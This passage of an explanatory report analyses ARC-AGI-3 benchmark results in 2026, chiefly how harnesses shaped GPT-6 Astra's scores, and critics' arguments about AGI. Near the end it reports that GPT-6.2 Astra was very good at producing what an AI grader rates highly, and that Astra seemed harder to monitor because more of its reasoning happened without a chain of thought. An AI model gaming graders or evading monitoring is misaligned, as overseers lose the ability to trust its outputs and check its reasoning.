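| Retained reasoning and compaction | 38.3% |
| NVIDIA's harness | 85.1% |
| Schema | 95.35% |

NVIDIA's researchers, in *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026), combined a memory system, the ability to run code and a 50-line guide to building a model of the game. Schema, the harness that Zeng, Wang and colleagues describe in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, has the model write the rules of each game as a program, test the program against what has happened so far and use it to plan. Schema's score is somewhat inflated, because the researchers reran every game that scored below 80 with more reasoning effort and kept the better result.

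*VISTA* (2026), for example, includes a prompt for the games that tells the model to use as few actions as possible, keep a revisable model of the game, predict the result of each move and record what it has learned in a file. The first instruction reveals how ARC Prize scores the test, which models are not told in the official test. The rest is sensible advice for exploring almost anything, and the developers use a similar prompt for other collections of games.

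Memory accounts for 25 points of Sol's improvement, and the much larger gains came only when developers added code and guidance. ARC Prize has a good case for discounting the guidance, because nobody briefed its human testers on strategy. It has a weaker case for discounting memory, because the testers could remember what they were thinking a moment earlier.

### GPT-6 Astra with both harnesses

In September ARC Prize tested memory on the hidden games using two harnesses. Throughout a game, the Standard harness carries forward any notes the model writes in its visible replies, but not its private reasoning. Astra wrote its notes in a compact symbolic shorthand. The Provider Adapter harness uses the memory features the developer designed for its model, which for Astra were the two settings from OpenAI's July post. It passes private reasoning from one request to the next, in a form ARC Prize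 cannot read, and compacts long conversations.

ARC Prize ran Astra at six levels of reasoning effort with each harness. These are the results, with costs to the nearest $100:

| Effort | Standard: score | Adapter: score | Standard: cost | Adapter: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
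| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

Higher effort levels usually cost less, probably because every move requires a new request that includes the history so far. Thinking longer makes a single move more expensive, but a model that understands the game sooner makes fewer moves and spends less time stuck. The adapter similarly saves money by sparing the model from working out the same things again. Across the 167 combinations of game and effort level that Astra solved with both harnesses, the adapter runs used 49 percent fewer tokens and took a little over a quarter of the time.

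Even the cheaper of the two headline runs cost about $342 per game, while ARC Prize had paid people no more than about $18 per game on average. All 12 runs cost more than the $10,000 limit in ARC Prize's testing policy.

ARC Prize also found that on 96 percent of levels, Astra at maximum effort with the adapter used fewer actions than the median person who completed the level. On average, it used 51.7 percent fewer per level. Before launch, ARC Prize had expected that an AI system might solve the games but would need much more exploration than people. The result makes it hard to argue that Astra won by trying everything, but it does not show that Astra thought more efficiently, because the scoring formula counts only actions.

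ARC Prize separately tested Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, which let it run code. In tu93, a maze game with guards, Astra wrote one program to find its way, another to handle combat and a third to predict the guards' patrols. ARC Prize treated the result as the combined performance of the model and its tools, since its human testers could not run code.

Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, pointed out that many reports had compared Astra's 99.9 percent with Sol's 7.8, although the first score came from the adapter and the second from the standard test. Her own outlet, The Next Web, had done the same. On the standard test, Sol scored 7.8 percent and Astra 62.7, which is still a very large improvement for two models released at most a few months apart. Constantin also reported that OpenAI, not ARC Prize, revised five published metrics after the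 launch. ARC Prize had ruled out using a harness for official scores in March, but now said it would report both results for each model, clearly labelled.

### Whether the adapter supplied the ability

Constantin credits the harness in her headline. Her best evidence is the bottom row of the table, where Astra scored 96.7 percent with the adapter and no reasoning effort. That is 34 points more than it scored with the Standard harness at maximum effort, so the choice of harness mattered more than the amount of reasoning.

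But the adapter contains no information about the games, and everything it preserves comes from the games or from Astra's own work. With the same two settings, GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 38.3 percent. The two models played different sets of games, but that is unlikely to explain a gap of about 60 points, so most of the gap must come from the model.

The bottom row also fits poorly with OpenAI's explanation. With reasoning effort set to none, there should be little or no private reasoning to retain, yet the adapter still raised the score by more than 61 points. Compaction probably accounts for most of the gain at that setting, or the two harnesses differ in some way that neither organisation has described. With the Standard harness, Astra also scored twice as high with no reasoning effort as with low effort. ARC Prize runs each setting only once, so this difference may be partly due to chance.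 Astra may also have worked through the problems in its visible replies, which the Standard harness keeps, because it could not reason privately.

ARC Prize defends the Standard harness on the grounds that it gives models from different companies the same interface and all the information needed to solve each game, leaving the model to decide what to write down. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to succeed under those conditions. This is reasonable, and Astra's score of 62.7 percent reflects a weakness in the model, since better notes would have helped it.

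However, this is more a weakness at note-taking than at learning unfamiliar games. ARC Prize's testing policy aims to give people and machines the same procedure, but the people at the test centre kept their train of thought from one key press to the next. The adapter score is the fairer measure of what the test was supposed to find out, which is whether AI can explore a new environment, work out its rules and reach a goal.

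### The scores in late 2026

Later models showed the same gap. Most of the scores below are from ARC Prize's December announcement, as reported by Faisal, and ARC Prize's *Results* gives more exact figures for some of them.

| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% or 81.2% | probably 97.7% |
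| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

Mowshowitz put Claude Fable 5.2's standard score at 79 percent in November, and Faisal put it at 81.2 percent in December. The difference could come from different effort levels or a later run, but ARC Prize has published nothing that settles it. Either score puts Fable first on the standard test, about nine to 11 points ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra. ARC Prize's results list also gives Fable a score of 97.72 percent without naming the harness. The list's figures for GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon match their adapter scores, so Fable's is probably an adapter score too.

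The ranking therefore depends on the harness. Fable leads with the Standard harness and GPT-6.2 Astra leads with the adapter, though differences of two or three points near 100 percent mean little. Not every recent model does well on the test. Inkling 2 Small, released in November, scored 81.7 percent on ARC-AGI-2 but 2.55 percent on ARC-AGI-3.

### The competition

ARC Prize's competition on the same test let entrants build any harness they liked but required them to use models that run offline. Tufa Labs won with 72.56 percent, according to Faisal, and Fields Model came second. Nobody claimed the $700,000 grand prize.

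Frieder describes an entry that scored 75.56 percent on the competition's public leaderboard, using one graphics card for nine hours. The model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, tests its ideas about a game in short bursts of actions. It saves confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable programs in files, so it can still use them after the conversation exceeds its context window. Frieder did not train the model on the test games, but the entry benefits from a designer who knew what kind of test it would face, so its score is not comparable with Astra's 70.3 percent on the standard test.

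Tufa Labs won an earlier milestone prize with a small Qwen model that wrote its own code, and found that hand-made tools made the model play worse. ARC Prize reports that Tufa credited its gains to better base models and the use of images. Tufa's harness also dropped the oldest messages, much as ARC Prize's standard test did, so a system can do fairly well with that limit. Alexis Fox and co-authors, who won the competition's paper prize, instead kept a complete record of everything the model had seen and done, and let the model search it with code.

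## What the critics conceded and maintained after GPT-6 Astra

ARC Prize's standard test discards a model's private reasoning after every move, so GPT-6 Astra had to write down whatever it needed to remember. When OpenAI announced the model on 3 September 2026, these notes attracted attention along with its scores. Marcus pointed out the same day that the notes looked like the explicit models of the world he had long said AI needed.

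### Astra's notes

In a game called s5i5, the player clicks on controls that rotate a hub and change the length of coloured mechanisms. ARC Prize published these extracts from Astra's notes, which refer to most colours by number:

| Note | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `L8: hub q2 (8↓). Lengths: 14=1…` | This is level 8, the hub is in rotation 2, and the colour-14 mechanism has length 1 |
| `9−=(39,4), rotate=(49,18), 14+=(59,11)` | Click at these coordinates to shorten colour 9, rotate the hub or lengthen colour 14 |
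| `extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1` | Change the colour-8 and colour-10 mechanisms in this order |

The notes cover the state of the game, what the controls do and a plan. In ARC Prize's spring replays, the models had often worked out what the controls did but got no further.

ARC Prize had seen similar notes from other models, but thought Astra's were unusually precise and dense. MindStudio, a software company, wrote on its blog that Claude Opus 5 had already turned puzzle layouts into algebraic notation. If so, this notation probably comes from training methods that the companies share rather than from a component unique to Astra.

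Nobody has shown how much the notes helped. ARC Prize could test this by changing a coordinate in a note and seeing whether Astra then clicks in the wrong place. Astra's near-perfect scores also came from the harness that preserves its private reasoning, and that reasoning may look nothing like the notes.

### Marcus's claim of vindication

In a post he labelled very tentative, Marcus called Astra "pretty impressive" and said multiple reports suggested a genuine advance. He had campaigned for symbolic world models, and found it "extraordinarily" vindicating that an OpenAI product now created and manipulated them.

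He kept most of his older objections. He wrote that success on ARC-AGI was not proof of AGI, and he expected many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world. He thought Astra would do best where answers can be checked. He was disappointed that OpenAI had revealed so little about how the system works, and complained that enthusiasts had received early access while sceptics had not. He said "THE key question" was how robust the new ability is.

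His claim of vindication is hard to judge because "symbolic" can describe three different arrangements:

| Where the symbols are | Who supplies them | What carries out the steps | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the system's design | Its engineers | A fixed program | Case and Danger's puzzle solver |
| In written notes | The trained network | The same network | Astra playing s5i5 |
| In computer code | The trained network | A Python interpreter | Astra playing tu93 with code |

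Marcus had mainly called for building symbol manipulation into the design of AI systems. In a 2020 essay, *The Next Decade in AI*, he proposed a hybrid architecture combining large-scale learning with symbol manipulation, built-in knowledge and internal models of the world. By July 2025 he also counted language models that run code as vindicating neurosymbolic AI.

Some evidence supports building symbolic methods into AI systems. Case and Danger combined their symbolic solver with NVARC, the neural system that won the 2025 competition, and report that the combination beat either part alone. It scored 31.5 percent on the ARC-AGI-2 competition leaderboard, but general-purpose models now score about three times as high on that test.

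Nothing public suggests that Astra has a built-in symbolic component, although OpenAI discloses too little to rule one out. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits research on pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment. When Astra writes a note such as `extend8 to3`, no separate program enforces its meaning, so the network has to read the note correctly on the next move. The case for calling the system neurosymbolic is much stronger when Astra uses code, because a Python interpreter follows fixed rules. In the maze game tu93, one program Astra wrote checked its predictions against what it saw.

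Marcus seems to have been right that an explicit model of an unfamiliar environment is useful, and probably wrong that engineers would have to build the symbolic machinery themselves. Where the symbols come from matters a great deal in the argument over scaling, although he could reply that it doesn't. If ordinary training produces symbolic models, developers get them by scaling up that training, so they are no longer an alternative to it.

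Astra also became much better at working without writing out its reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute estimated that Astra could handle tasks of about 31 minutes without a chain of thought, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the newsletter Latent Space's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Marcus noted that Astra seemed harder to monitor than earlier systems. A growing share of what it can do therefore happens inside the network, where nobody knows whether it uses anything like symbols.

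The evidence on robustness is mixed so far. Astra did well at every effort level with its reasoning preserved, so its success on these games was not a fluke. Other companies' models soon came close. ARC Prize lists Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.1 percent in November. But Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol both scored 61 on a broad index run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, and Astra did slightly worse than Sol on tests of banking support and long documents.

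Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, described a different weakness in the updated version, GPT-6.2 Astra. He wrote that it solved extremely hard problems but struggled to work out what the user wanted. He also found it very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly. These observations fit Marcus's forecast about open-ended tasks, but they provide little evidence about whether Astra's symbolic models would work outside games.

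### Chollet's forecast and the invention gap

Chollet, who had called o3 a breakthrough in 2024, revised his expectations for the second time in two years after GPT-6 Astra. He said that progress had been twice as fast as he predicted, and he brought forward his forecast for AGI, according to Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026), a Portuguese summary of a report in The Decoder. Latent Space reports that he saw the rise from under 1 percent to nearly 100 percent in six months as a sign of rapid progress in the ability to act independently.

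That is a significant concession from someone who said in January that closing the efficiency gap on an earlier test would take new science. In a post that Chollet reviewed, ARC Prize called Astra "a noticeable step-function change". It also described an unexpected pattern in which leading models tend either to miss how a game works or, once they understand it, to play about as efficiently as people.

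Chollet and his colleagues did not conclude that AGI had arrived. ARC Prize pointed out that its games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world. *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* (Bauschard, 2026) reports that Mike Knoop saw invention as the major remaining gap. Astra can pursue goals in an unfamiliar environment, but Knoop had seen no evidence that it could come up with new concepts or research programmes of its own.

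By December the organisers were calling this the "invention gap", which Faisal describes as the difference between applying known ideas and creating new ones. ARC-AGI-4, which ARC Prize plans to launch in the first quarter of 2027, is supposed to test it.

When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that a perfect score would not prove AGI, and it has always planned to replace its tests, so it would be unfair to say that it only moved the goalposts after losing. But a test of invention differs from the earlier puzzles and games, which members of the public could solve without training. Most people never produce a new scientific idea, so unless ARC-AGI-4 asks for the small inventions of everyday life, a model could fail it and still be as capable as most adults.

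The test will also be hard to score. If a program can recognise a good invention, a company can use the same kind of program to reward its models in training, as DeepSeek did with mathematics. If people have to judge, they may disagree about what counts as new. Bauschard describes a cleaner experiment that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has suggested. It would train a system only on what people knew in 1910 and test whether the system develops general relativity. That would be a very demanding standard for human-level intelligence, since almost no one in 1910 could have done it.

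Evidence in late 2026 supported both sides. *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark* (Buntz, 2026) reported Astra's score alongside an experiment in which AI agents had six days and $3,000 to do research. The agents ran experiments and wrote papers competently, but they kept pursuing weak hypotheses, and reviewers rejected the results. The experiment predates Astra, so it shows only that earlier agents were poor at choosing what to study.

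Results in mathematics are evidence against a wide gap. Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, while working with Claude, and OpenAI produced a proof about the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids. According to Faisal, ARC Prize explains such results by saying that AI can work exhaustively through open problems once someone has formalised them. This explanation still separates solving problems from posing them. It is less convincing as a way to separate old ideas from new ones, because mathematicians had tried the known ideas on the Riemann hypothesis for more than 160 years.

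### Mitchell, Kambhampati and LeCun

The other three critics seem not to have published a response to Astra by early December 2026, but their most recent work gives some idea of how the result bears on their positions.

Mitchell asks whether a model understands a concept well enough to use it in a new form. The later levels of ARC-AGI-3 partly test this, and Astra finished nearly all of them. Her group's 2026 study, *PotARCin*, tested only models older than Astra.

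In tu93, Astra checked its guesses against something outside itself, as Kambhampati has long recommended, but it also wrote the checking program. That program could contain mistakes, so it doesn't provide the guarantee he wants from a sound verifier. His warning against treating a model's intermediate text as a record of its thinking also applies to Astra's notes until someone tests whether changing the notes changes its moves.

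LeCun left Meta in late 2025 to start a company that builds models of the physical world. The simple grids of ARC-AGI-3 are a very poor substitute for that world. Astra's planning in the benchmark's games counts against the broader idea that a model built on language cannot plan. But LeCun's argument concerned systems that learn only from text, and Astra can also use visual input from a computer screen.

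### The "AGI era"

At Astra's launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it was not unreasonable to believe that the world was now in the AGI era, and ended with "Welcome to the AGI era." Bauschard points out that Brockman was talking about how people may later see the moment and did not say Astra had passed a test for AGI. Brockman also described AGI as more of a mission or spiritual concept. His claim is uninformative because it is so loose that it can hardly be wrong.

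OpenAI's charter sets a more definite standard, defining AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI has its own test of such work, GDPval, but EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) notes that the company reported no GDPval result for Astra. Latent Space reports that Astra rated about 80 points below GPT-5.6 Sol on Artificial Analysis's version of the test. On the usual scale for such ratings, that means judges would prefer Astra's work in about 39 percent of comparisons. But Astra gained about as much over Sol on a test of longer office projects.

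Knoop replied that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet", according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, who had said in March that he thought AGI had been achieved, posted on 6 September, "AGI has arrived." Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* quotes Marcus's answer that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions" and was trying to take over a scientific question "by corporate fiat".

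Marcus's complaint about definitions is fair, but the research firm Forrester made a similar one about him. It said he had helped write a definition of AGI but then shifted the debate to ten tasks from a bet, several of which looked more like tests of superintelligence.

### The bet with Miles Brundage

Marcus made the bet at the end of 2024 with Miles Brundage, who had recently left his job advising OpenAI on its readiness for AGI. If AI can do at least eight of the ten tasks by the end of 2027, as decided by a panel of judges, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. Otherwise Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses.

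In his September post, Marcus wrote that no AI had succeeded at any of the tasks, as far as he knew. By December, that was open to dispute for at least three:

| Task, in brief | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Follow a new film, including its twists and jokes, and explain it without inventing anything | Not clearly shown |
| Do the same for a new novel, including what the text only implies | Not clearly shown |
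| Write engaging short biographies and obituaries without obvious fabrications | Not clearly shown |
| Learn the basics of almost any new video game within hours and solve original puzzles in it | Shown for small, simple games |
| Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | Not clearly shown |
| Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description | Not clearly shown |
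| Write Pulitzer-calibre books with little or no human help | No known example |
| Write Oscar-calibre screenplays with little or no human help | No known example |
| Make Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries with little or no human help | Disputable |
| Convert any proof in the mathematical literature into a form a computer can check | Probably close |

The video game task closely resembles ARC-AGI-3, although Marcus's post did not connect the two. Astra learned dozens of unfamiliar ARC-AGI-3 games without instructions, usually in fewer moves than people. But these games have no time pressure and little detail, so success at them doesn't show that Astra could learn "almost any" video game. Astra also became champion in a Pokémon game in about 18 hours, compared with nearly 97 for GPT-5.6 Sol. That result is less relevant because the internet is full of advice on how to play Pokémon.

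Mathematicians have begun to use Astra to translate proofs into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. One said he did this almost as fast as he worked out the ideas. Researchers also used Lean to check a new result that lowered a known bound on gaps between prime numbers from 246 to 186. If AI can help to formalise new research this way, it can probably do the same for older proofs, but the bet requires it to handle arbitrary ones.

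The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is the best candidate for the discovery task. It is surely as important as Nobel-winning work, but Alpöge worked on it with Claude, so the judges would have to decide how much of the work was his and whether a mathematical proof counts as a scientific discovery.

Fabrication is still an obstacle for the biographies and legal briefs. Artificial Analysis found that Astra's hallucination rate on its knowledge test had fallen from 92 to 51 percent, a large improvement but still a high rate. OpenAI reported 4.2 percent on its own test. According to TNW, the company briefly changed that figure to 2 percent on launch day before changing it back, and Stanford researchers complained that OpenAI had not said how many questions the test contained. Neither test measures how often Astra invents facts when it can look them up, as a biographer or lawyer would.

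The programming task also remains difficult. Astra scored 46.7 percent on MirrorCode, a programming test run by Epoch AI, and the bet requires long programs that reliably contain no bugs.

Forrester's criticism is fair for the three tasks that mention prizes. Hardly anyone can write a Pulitzer-calibre book or make a Nobel-calibre discovery, so failing at these tasks doesn't show that a system falls short of ordinary human ability. However, Marcus chose the tasks long before Astra, so he did not invent them to discount its success. The other seven are much closer to what a competent person or professional can do, but Brundage needs AI to master eight of the ten by the end of 2027, so he will lose unless it manages at least one of the prize tasks.
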